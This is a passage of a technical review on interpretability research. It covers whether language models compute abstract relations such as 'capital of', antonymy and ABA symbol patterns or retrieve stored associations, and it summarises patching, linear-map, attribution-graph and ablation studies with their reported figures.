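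Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar in transformers. They asked the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and converted the last position's state into word scores after every layer. In the middle layers the top word was "Poland". At layer 19, the output of the feed-forward network abruptly changed it to "Warsaw".

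Merullo and colleagues then inserted this output vector into runs on unrelated text, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition makes the model predict "China", and nothing in the text suggests capitals. Inserting the vector, which came from a prompt about Poland, changed the top prediction to "Beijing". They therefore call the update content-independent.

A small calculation shows how one vector can serve every country. The score of a word depends linearly on the state, if we ignore rescaling and the attention heads in the layers that follow, so adding the update adds a fixed amount to each word's score. With invented numbers:

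| | China | Beijing | Shanghai | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the state for "China" | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Added by the update | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The update is the same for Poland and China and doesn't favor Warsaw over Beijing. In that sense, it passes the kind of patching test that defines content independence. But the calculation also fits the retrieval account, because "Beijing" scores highest by getting both pushes, and the sum doesn't have to represent any connection between a country and a city.

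Over the whole set of countries and territories, the effect was much weaker than in this example. The right capital rose on average from about tenth place to third and came first in only 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated those countries with their capitals, for instance because the countries seldom appear in the training text. Uppercasing a word, which needs no knowledge of the world, worked in 53.5% of cases, but forming the past tense worked in only 7.8%.

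The model uses this mechanism to recall what it learned in training, and appears not to use it when the answer is in the prompt. When the text already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" became the top word at layer 16 and "Poland" never did. Merullo and colleagues also removed 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and tested it on giving the colour of an object. Accuracy fell by 73%, to almost nothing, when the model had to change the colour word from "brown" to "Brown", and by 17% when it could copy the word unchanged.

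A prompt that states the capitals and ports of invented countries would probably bypass the capitals mechanism, because the model must retrieve the answer from the prompt. Researchers can therefore test the mechanism only on countries the model has learned about. Merullo and colleagues also found it only in one-to-one relations, and their intervention for capitals had weaker effects in GPT-J.

### A linear map from country to capital

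The vector-arithmetic study followed the last position in the prompt. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, started at the subject instead, which is the country in "capital of" or the musician in "plays the instrument". They asked how the model gets from the subject's state in a middle layer, s, to the final state from which it predicts the answer, o. For many relations, a simple formula comes close:

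o ≈ Ws + b

W is a matrix and b a vector. Both belong to the relation and stay the same for every subject. The formula is a linear relational embedding, and it comes from the standard way of approximating a curve by a straight line. Let F be the model's real computation from s to o for a given relation. Near a known subject s₀:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

If the states were single numbers, with s₀ = 2, F(s₀) = 10 and a slope of 3, then b would be 4, and the output for a subject with s = 4 would be 3 × 4 + 4 = 16. In a real model, each entry of W gives how much one number in the output changes for a small change in one number in the input. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation. They also multiplied W by a constant, because the slopes were too shallow.

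They judged the result by two measures. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same word. Causality uses the formula in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, the researchers compute which change to the subject's state should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here o′ is the final state for a guitarist. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts "guitar". In GPT-J, the formula was faithful for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. For other relations, such as a company's chief executive, the model often predicted the correct answer but the formula did not.

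A map estimated from eight countries gives the right capitals for others, as a relation that applies to any filler would, but it may only read out a capital that the model has already retrieved. The map worked poorly when the researchers applied it to the subject's raw embedding, before the first layers had processed it. Earlier work had suggested that these layers add facts to the subject's state, so that the state for Miles Davis comes to include the trumpet and his birthplace.

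Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested this suspicion on 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data. Faithfulness varied widely and was 88% for capitals but only 7% for a person's father. The researchers then built a second readout that used slopes in the same way but took them from neutral prompts such as "France is known for", so it contained no information about any relation. They checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answer when asked for the capital, the currency and so on.

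The ranking predicted faithfulness well (ρ = 0.74). The linear formula tends to work for the relations whose answers already stand out in the subject's state. The correlation was positive in all seven models that Rohweder and colleagues tested, though it was as low as 0.43 in GPT-J. They point out that the correlation does not show that the formula uses what the readout finds.

A second experiment in the same paper points to a larger role for the relation. It uses 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Turkey, and mixes terms from the formulas for "capital of" and "largest city of". With both Ws and b from "capital of", the formula gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. It also gave 12 correct capitals with b from "capital of" and Ws from "largest city of", but none with b alone. So the constant b carries much of the information about which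 relation the prompt is about, the term Ws carries the information about the country, and the two work together even when they come from different relations. The reverse swap worked less well. When the formula for largest cities took its Ws from "capital of", its correct answers fell from 12 to 8.

### Attribution graphs for capitals and antonyms

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced both relations in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method approximates the feed-forward layers with a large set of features. Each feature is active for something a person can usually recognise, such as Texas. An attribution graph then shows which features increase or reduce the activity of others on a given prompt.

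For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated a second group, which the researchers labelled "say a capital", and the two groups together promoted "Austin". A direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model appeared to use an association alongside the two-step route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the state is a real intermediate step. The "say a capital" features, however, promote capital cities in general, and the retrieval account already includes such an effect.

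The antonym example is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found features for "small" and for "opposite" that were active in all three languages. They could replace either set independently. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, and replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the word for "cold". Both "large" and "little" often occur near "small", so association with "small" alone could not determine which one the model produces. The model must at least store associations that depend on the relation, like a table with one entry for "small, opposite" and another for "small, synonym".

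Looking up a word in such a table is still retrieval, because the table works only for the words in it. The graphs also do not explain why attention heads attend where they do, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Analogies that fail although the model knows the facts

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts of the form "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", with the answer "George Orwell". They dropped any analogy that the model could complete without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair, because a model that only followed associations would not need the first half. They also asked the model directly who wrote the two books, to avoid counting missing knowledge as a failure of reasoning.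 For each model, they then sampled 500 analogies that it completed correctly and 500 that it did not.

The researchers blocked attention from the last position to earlier words and found that blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, while the answer depended mainly on the states of "Jane Austen" and "1984" in the middle and upper layers. To see what those two entities' states contained, they patched them into another prompt that made the model describe them in words. Facts about the entities appeared about equally often in successes and failures, but the relation, "author of", appeared much less often in failures.

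They then tried to repair failed analogies in two ways. First, without any patching, they replaced the first pair in the prompt with one from a successful analogy with the same relation. This corrected between 32.3% and 38.4% of the failures, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the state of the second item, such as "Jane Austen", onto the word "as", which links the two halves. This corrected 25.9% to 38.1% of the remaining failures. Together, the two repairs fixed between 49.8% and 61.9% of all failures. The patching figures are for the best combination of layers, so they somewhat overstate how well patching works in general.

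The second repair suggests that a model can extract a relation and still fail to apply it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly find it easy to apply a relation once they have identified it. The selection of the analogies matters more to the dispute about abstraction. It excluded analogies in which "1984" alone leads to "George Orwell", but it could not exclude those in which "1984" and another writer's name together lead to that answer. "Jane Austen" makes other authors more likely, whether or not the model represents the fact that Austen wrote *Persuasion*. The small effect of blocking "Persuasion" fits this explanation, but it also fits the view of Lee and colleagues that "Jane Austen" has by then absorbed the relation from the earlier words.

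The same paper also tests analogies that rely less on familiar pairs. The model had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third, and the wrong choice shared more words with the third story. A simple classifier using the model's middle-layer representations could tell analogous pairs of stories from similar ones about 83% of the time. When the model chose correctly, its representations of the words in the two analogous stories also matched more closely. These results are correlational because the researchers did not intervene on the story representations.

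### How often the pair occurred in training

The best evidence for the retrieval account comes from counting how often a relation's subject and answer appear together in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues suspected that this frequency explains why the linear formula of Hernandez and colleagues works for some relations and not for others (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025).

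To find out, they needed a model whose training data they could search. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, because its developers published both the training text and the means to reconstruct the order in which the model received it. The researchers searched roughly 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 names from 25 factual relations. They counted one co-occurrence whenever both names of a pair, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same training sequence, a fixed-length stretch of text, whether or not it stated that Paris is the capital. The search took about a day on 900 processors. They had no such record for GPT-J, so they estimated the counts from an index of its training documents.

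They also used eight saved versions of OLMo from different points in training, the earliest after 41 billion tokens. For each version and each relation, they estimated W and b and measured causality, the share of successful edits. They dropped one relation, "landmark on continent", because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

The average co-occurrence of subject and answer correlated with causality at r = 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the answer's, so co-occurrence adds information beyond how common the words are. Nearly every relation had a causality score over 0.9 once its average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It did not matter when in training the model reached that count. A relation with enough co-occurrences had a good linear map even at the earliest stage, when the model was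 still poor at most tasks.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse. They estimated how often an answer had appeared in the training data from the quality of the linear map and the model's confidence in the answer, and were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their estimates of how often a subject and its answer had appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

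If the linear map were a general procedure for finding capitals, it might seem odd for it to depend so closely on how often particular countries and capitals occur together. But the evidence is correlational, and Merullo, Smith and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining the model on altered text. The correlation was also only 0.42 for eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit. Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 for factual relations in OLMo 3, lower than the 0.57 for the frequency of the answer alone. They measured faithfulness instead of causality and counted whole documents, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of the first study, but co-occurrence may matter less than that study suggested.

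Frequency also affects the linear map more than it affects the model's ability to answer. Given five examples, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, even though star and constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average, but the linear map's causality score for that relation was 44%. The model must recall these facts in some other way that nobody has yet identified.

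Dependence on frequency does not prove lookup, because frequent exposure may also be how a model learns an abstract relation. It needs training on many countries and their capitals before it can separate what "capital of" means from what is particular to France, and it may never do so for a relation with few examples. The thresholds fit this explanation too, because they are averages for a whole relation, not counts for individual pairs. Both accounts predict some effect of frequency, since a model can't recall a capital it has never encountered.

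A better comparison would use rare pairs within a common relation. If the model has learned "capital of" as a general procedure, the linear map should work for little-known countries too. In the experiment with 22 countries, the map found 7 of 9 capitals for the countries in the original dataset, but only 5 of 13 for the added ones, which are rarer in text. It gave Paris for both Morocco and Ivory Coast, which looks like association, since France has close historical ties to both. But a general map would also fail if the model's state for a rare country did not contain the capital, and the model answered correctly for all 22 countries when it used its full computation.

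### Why familiar pairs cannot decide between the explanations

The studies show that something in the model represents the task and can be separated from the query. Researchers can extract it from prompts about some words and add it to prompts about others, where it changes the answer in the predicted way. This rules out the simplest form of retrieval, in which "Italy" leads directly to "Rome" regardless of the rest of the prompt. The studies don't settle whether this part of the model represents a relation between two roles or only a kind of answer.

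If a researcher adds the capitals vector to "Italy →", both accounts predict "Rome", and if "Italy" is changed to "Kenya", both predict "Nairobi". Exchanging the fillers is meant to distinguish the two accounts, but with real countries the model already has a stored association between each new filler and the right answer.

The answer may also be present before the circuit uses the relation. If the state for "Italy" already contains "Rome", along with pasta and the Colosseum, the rest of the circuit only has to select it. Using the relation to select "Rome" would be a modest kind of abstraction, but a fixed bias toward capitals over food and monuments would produce the same result.

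The usual methods make the problem worse by concentrating on well-known pairs. Todd and colleagues reported results for queries that the model could answer from ten examples, Hernandez and colleagues evaluated only facts that the model recalled correctly, and Lee and colleagues required facts that the model had already learned. These restrictions are sensible, since no one can study how a model recalls a fact it hasn't learned, but they also keep the pairs for which the model has the strongest associations.

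Antonyms suit the question better than capitals because the possible answers don't form a recognisable class. Comparing Canberra with Sydney would not show that a model uses a relation, because a push towards capitals would be enough to favour Canberra and a push towards big cities enough to favour Sydney. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that a person's father and mother would make the strongest test, since both answers are people and the two relations share 748 subjects in the dataset. They could not run it, because the linear formula was faithful for only 7% of subjects in either relation and almost never produced the right name.

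## Whether the parts that represent a relation are the parts that produce the answer

If a component computes with a relation, its output must stay the same when surface details change, such as the words or layout of the prompt, and that output must affect the answer. An attention head can meet only one of these conditions. For example, it might produce the same vector for every antonym prompt, although no later layer uses that vector. Or it might be essential for completing a list of antonym pairs but do something quite different when the same question comes with four answer options.

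Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a small vision model that counts the objects in an image. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the count from the model's internal states, and they also patched those states, replacing them with states from another image. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the states at the objects' positions with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those states did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but patching changed the answer.

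Language models also contain information that does not drive their answers. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could tell which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from the states of tokens throughout it. But when they copied a token's state into a prompt without examples, the model performed the task only if the state came from certain tokens, above all the colon just before an answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a model is about to answer "true" or "false". Of the 100 internal features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for relations. A linear map could often recover an item's parent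 in a hierarchy from the states of Qwen3 14B, but the directions it identified only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

### Seven relations in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues looked for both properties in the same attention heads. Their 2026 study covers seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appears in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs involving French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, and ran them on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion.

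They gave every head two scores. The patching score is the head's average effect on the correct answer, as in the function-vector method, but averaged over all three formats. The concept score, which comes from representational similarity analysis, is high if the head's outputs are similar for prompts that share a relation, whatever their format. Summing the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores gives a concept vector, the counterpart of a function vector.

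The two rankings pick out different heads at the top:

| Heads on both lists | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The heads that matter most for the answer are not the ones that represent the relation most consistently. However, the two properties seem somewhat related. In all four models, the lists of the top 100 heads for each property share roughly three to seven times as many heads as chance would give. For example, Llama 70B has 5,120 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about two (100 × 100 ÷ 5,120), and the actual lists share six.

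In Llama 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from word-pair prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Those from prompts of the same question type were very similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and less strongly by prompt format.

When Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice prompts with the word itself, the function vectors still grouped by format, so having to produce a letter does not fully explain why these prompts differ. Patching within one format could favour heads specific to that format, so the researchers also patched from one format into another. The top five heads always included some of the same function-vector heads and never any of the top five concept heads.

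However, orthogonal vectors can still have similar effects. In the cross-format test, inserting a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into English word-pair prompts raised the probability of the right word by as much as 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was 0.02. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared vectors for 12 tasks across eight prompt templates in six models. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most about 1% more of the variation in how well one template's vector worked on another. Nadaf built the vectors differently, and templates such as "The opposite of X is" already name the task, so this result does not contradict the multiple-choice result. But it is a reason not to infer different functions from the angle between two vectors.

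### Steering the answer for "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested what each vector does by using prompts with conflicting examples. One prompt contains three antonym pairs and two English-to-French translations, and ends with "salty →". Without an added vector, Llama 70B assigns a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French word "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the model's state at the last position. The table lists the two tokens whose probability rose most, with the increases in percentage points.

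| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet, and the bracket opens an answer such as "(d)". The function vector therefore carries the prompt format as well as the relation. The one from multiple-choice prompts does not produce an antonym, whereas the concept vector promotes "sweet" every time.

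Concept vectors from English prompts might work just by promoting English words, so the researchers repeated the test with Spanish antonyms and translations from Spanish into English. The vectors then made the Spanish antonym more likely. They seem to strengthen the relation while the rest of the prompt determines the language.

"Salty" is a favourable example. Across the relations, function vectors usually had a larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. In Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 version of this test, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts hardly worked either. The 2026 study also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so it shows how the model responds to an amplified signal, which is weaker evidence that the model relies on the signal at normal strength.

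Concept vectors have very little effect if the prompt contains no examples. In the 2025 paper, function vectors alone produced the right answer about 50% of the time in Llama 8B and 58% in Llama 70B, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. The researchers conclude that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen one that examples in the prompt already demonstrate, as the three antonym pairs do for "salty". They also found cases in which the concept vector represented the correct relation but the model's answer was wrong.

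All seven relations are familiar, and so are the word pairs, so these results concern invariance to format and leave content independence untested.

### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 paper also looked for concept vectors of two relations that depend less on word meaning, "previous" and "next". Some prompts used familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and others asked for the word or letter just before or after an asterisk. No head represented these relations consistently across the tasks. The best concept score was 0.16, against 0.75 for relations such as antonym. Llama 70B still got 98% of the familiar-list items and 62% of the asterisk items right, so it must answer them some other way.

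Opiełka and colleagues link the missing representation to failures on letter-string problems. In these problems, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". Some prompts supply a shuffled alphabet, and the model has to use its order. Llama 70B's accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place, 5% with five, and zero with ten or more. With an alphabet of symbols it was 15%, where guessing would give 10%. The concept vectors for each kind of task formed a separate cluster, with no sign that slightly shuffled alphabets were closer to the normal one than heavily shuffled ones were.

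This fits the idea that the model has no general "next" to apply to a new order, but the link is only a correlation. Each alphabet had just 20 prompts, and the 35% score on the normal alphabet suggests that the puzzle format is itself difficult. The representation might also be nonlinear, as the researchers acknowledge.

A head could also apply "next" without producing a label for it. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that, given a number, day or month, promote the one that follows, such as "Tuesday" for "Monday" or "eight" for "seven". Because those outputs differ, similarity analysis could give such a head a low score even though it performs the same operation each time. However, these heads rely on orders learned in training, so they would not help with a shuffled alphabet.

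### Patterns of words and symbols

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on patterns that do not depend on the particular words used. Each prompt begins with three solved sequences that have the same pattern but different items. It then gives the first seven items of another sequence, for example "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and the model must supply the eighth, "risk". The study uses eight such patterns, written in English words, German words or symbols.

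Pinier and colleagues gave each head a brain score as well as patching and concept scores. People had solved a version of the task with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity at their scalps. The brain score measured how closely the similarities between a head's outputs for different patterns matched the similarities between people's frontal brain responses to those patterns. It was almost unrelated to the patching score, with an average correlation of 0.017. Its correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 and was negative in some models.

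The researchers then removed more and more heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads.

| Score used to order the heads | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing concept heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, so these heads have some effect. But the list of concept heads in Llama 70B covers 19.5% of the model's heads, or about 1,000, and a list that long may also contain more function-vector heads than a random one. The random sets also came from different layers, which can affect the comparison.

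The items a head attends to can be a misleading guide to its role. A large group of other heads attends to the item that occurs only once, which in the example is the answer, "risk". People tend to look there too. Yet removing 800 of these heads from Llama 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. Another group attends to repeated items. Removing 130 of those lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later concept heads on every trial, so the model lost accuracy while still representing the pattern.

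This design comes closer to testing content independence than the antonym study, because a high concept score requires similar outputs for the same pattern in words and in symbols. But the causal tests used only English words, so they cannot establish that the heads that produce the answer for words also produce it for symbols. Llama 8B and 70B had between 18.5% and 33% accuracy with symbols, compared with about 90% for English words without answer options. The prompt may explain some of that gap, since adding a chat format raised another Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with symbols from 33.5% to 80.5%.

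### Separate steps or a backup

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for the separation. Concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which then apply it. Alternatively, concept heads may belong to a redundant circuit that normally contributes little.

There is some precedent for separate steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are active when a text mentions capitals and others that are active just before the model names one. Yang and colleagues found that, in classification prompts, some heads identify the possible labels and others select the correct one, although both kinds act directly on the label scores, so neither is a pure detector. Other evidence favours a backup, since the two kinds of head lie in similar layers and patching a concept head alone has little effect. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods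 yield a common task representation in language models?*, also found that examples and written instructions engage different, partly overlapping heads, so a model may well have several routes to the same task.

The existing results don't fit either explanation neatly. If concept heads pass the relation on, patching them should restore some of the answer, unless several have to be patched at the same time. If they are only a backup, removing them should do little harm while the main circuit works, but their removal lowered accuracy in the pattern study. Neither explanation easily accounts for the failure without examples, because either a detector or a complete backup might be expected to make the model perform the task.

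Ablating concept heads and function-vector heads, separately and together, would help show whether and how the concept heads affect the answer. If they act only through the function-vector heads, removing both groups should do no more damage than removing the function-vector heads alone. If they are a backup, removing both should do much more damage. Researchers would need to compare the damage in each case with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

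*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows why the joint test matters. Pythia 1B had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Removing the heads that attend to "Mary" raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to "John" lowered it by 33. Removing both sets lowered it by 53 points, and the model then scored "John" above "Mary" on average. Removing the "Mary" heads therefore lowered accuracy only when the "John" heads were also removed.

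A second measurement would test whether the function-vector heads depend on the concept heads. Researchers could ablate the concept heads and check whether the function-vector heads still produce different outputs for antonyms and synonyms. If those outputs become harder to tell apart, and restoring the original outputs brings back the right answer, the concept heads supply information that the function-vector heads use. If the outputs stay the same, the two groups work independently.

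## Pretrained models tested with arbitrary tokens

A model can't complete a prompt made of random tokens by recalling stored pairs like Italy and Rome. Yang and colleagues used such prompts in the 2025 paper that introduced symbol abstraction heads. They filled the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus et al. had played to infants with tokens drawn at random from the English part of Llama 3 70B's vocabulary. After two complete trios, the model finished the third correctly 95% of the time.

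Yang and colleagues think this accuracy alone strongly suggests symbol processing. But accuracy can be misleading even here, since some small models that Li and Webb trained generalised well and still had a low flip rate.

The model also learned embeddings for arbitrary tokens such as "ptest" and "ilege" in training, and it may have learned, one token at a time, that each matches itself. Associations between the tokens therefore can't have contributed to the 95% result, but the result doesn't show whether the model could do the same with a token whose embedding was never trained.

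### One prompt through three stages

One of the prompts is "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe ?", with the answer "ks". In the original format a caret separates the tokens and each trio has its own line, so the model predicts the answer at the caret after "ixe". Yang and colleagues propose that it gets there in three steps:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third item of each complete trio. At the second "iac", such a head compares the token with the two before it and finds that it matches the first. It then adds a vector that means roughly "same as the first item", which is role A. At the second "ptest" it adds nearly the same vector.
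2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the final caret. They attend to the third items of the complete trios and copy the role from there, which amounts to a prediction that an A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also work at the final caret. They look for the item in the unfinished trio that has role A and copy the token itself, "ks".

In the ABB prompt "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks ?", the third item in each complete triple repeats the second, so the symbolic induction heads predict B and the retrieval heads again copy "ks".

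For the last step to work, the model must already have linked "ks" to role A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a role vector to the state at "ks", but they did not test this directly. Earlier research had found this mechanism for people and objects in short stories and for their attributes.

### How attention can leave out the tokens

The symbol abstraction heads have to compare tokens and then produce an output that doesn't depend on which tokens they compared. Yang and colleagues took the idea from the abstractor, a variant of the transformer with a special operation called relational cross-attention. It differs from ordinary attention in one term:

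ordinary attention: output at position i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)

relational cross-attention: output at position i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

In both kinds of attention, wᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight, which comes from matching queries with keys. The head in ordinary attention mixes values v(xⱼ) computed from the tokens, whereas in relational cross-attention it mixes vectors sⱼ that the model learned in training and that do not depend on the tokens.

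Suppose the first item of a trio has s₁ = (1, 0) and the second has s₂ = (0, 1). At the third item of "iac ilege iac", the weights might be 0.9 on the first item and 0.1 on the second. The output is then 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1). The trio "ptest yi ptest" gives the same output if the match is equally strong, and "ilege iac iac" gives (0.1, 0.9). The tokens affect the output only through the weights, so the output records only which positions matched.

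Llama has no separate vectors sⱼ. The hypothesis is that some of its ordinary heads have learned to do something similar. The state at each position contains information about both the item's token and its place in the trio, and a head's values could encode only the place.

The output could also retain some information about which token was used. If "ptest" matched itself less strongly than "iac" does, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output would be (0.7, 0.3). This would still indicate role A, but a later layer could in principle tell the two tokens apart.

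An objection to the whole task is that this kind of match is unusually easy for attention, because two copies of a token start with the same embedding and attention works by comparing vectors. A transformer has no comparable advantage in detecting that one word is the opposite of another. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same operation could represent a broader class of relations, but success with ABA does not show that it does.

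### Same token, different role

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues patched between prompts in two kinds of pairs. One kind keeps the same answer token but changes its role, and the other keeps the same rule but changes the token.

| | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Role pair | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → **ks** | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks → **ks** |
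| Token pair | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → **ks** | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks → **ixe** |

In both pairs, a successful patch moves the answer from "ks" towards "ixe", but for different reasons. In the role pair, the answer to both prompts is "ks", so patching a head that carries the answer token changes nothing. Patching a head that carries the role replaces A with B, which is "ixe" in the receiving prompt. In the token pair, both prompts follow ABA, so patching a head that carries the role changes nothing, while patching one that carries the token brings in "ixe".

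The researchers used the role pair at the third items to look for symbol abstraction heads and at the final caret to look for symbolic induction heads. They used the token pair at the final caret to look for retrieval heads. The causal mediation score measures the shift:

score = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks" after patching) − (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks" before patching)

For example, if patching raises the logit of "ixe" from 9 to 9.6 and lowers that of "ks" from 14 to 13.4, the score is (9.6 − 13.4) − (9 − 14) = 1.2. The model would still answer "ks", so a positive score only means that the logits moved in the predicted direction. The strongest single heads in Llama 70B scored roughly 0.5 to 1.2.

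Patching the outputs of whole layers produced role effects in early layers at the third items, then in middle layers at the final caret. Token effects appeared later, also at the final caret. Relatively few individual heads had effects too large to attribute to chance, and the three kinds of head hardly overlapped.

The role pair controls for the possibility that two random tokens happen to be related. Both prompts contain exactly the same tokens, and the third item of each complete trio is also the same, so a chance link between "ks" and "ixe" would not systematically produce the predicted shift. But because the tokens are the same, the design cannot show that a head's output would still work in a prompt with other tokens.

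### Attention patterns and the trace of the token

The heads attended mostly where the hypothesis predicted. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA trios and to the second in ABB trios. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items of the complete trios, and retrieval heads attended from the same caret to the answer item. For symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, the pattern was clearer in the second trio than in the first.

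Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts and computed how well the similarities matched a pattern based on roles and one based on tokens:

| Output of | Correlation with roles | Correlation with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The order is as predicted, but the outputs are not purely abstract. Even the symbolic induction heads, whose correlation with tokens is close to zero, produced visibly more similar outputs for prompts that share a token than for prompts that don't. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements the three stages only approximately.

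For the final version, Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads' outputs also encode the role in a form that doesn't depend on the token. They trained a linear probe to tell A from B using the outputs on one set of tokens, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so part of the output marks the role in the same way for different tokens. It is less clear whether later layers use only that part, because the patching experiments replaced each head's whole output, including the trace of the token.

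The queries, keys and values of the symbol abstraction heads fit the hypothesis less closely. The values followed the roles (0.67) much more than the tokens (0.17), as relational cross-attention requires. The keys should mainly have contained tokens, because the heads have to compare these, but the keys also followed the roles more closely (0.62 against 0.22). Yang and colleagues describe the keys as a mixture of both.

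In the similarity analysis, the outputs of the symbolic induction heads matched the role pattern less well when Llama answered wrongly (a correlation of 0.49) than when it answered correctly (0.63). The difference was smaller for symbol abstraction heads (0.47 and 0.52).

### Ablation, and comparison with other heads

To test whether the heads are necessary, the researchers ablated more and more of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they ablated low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

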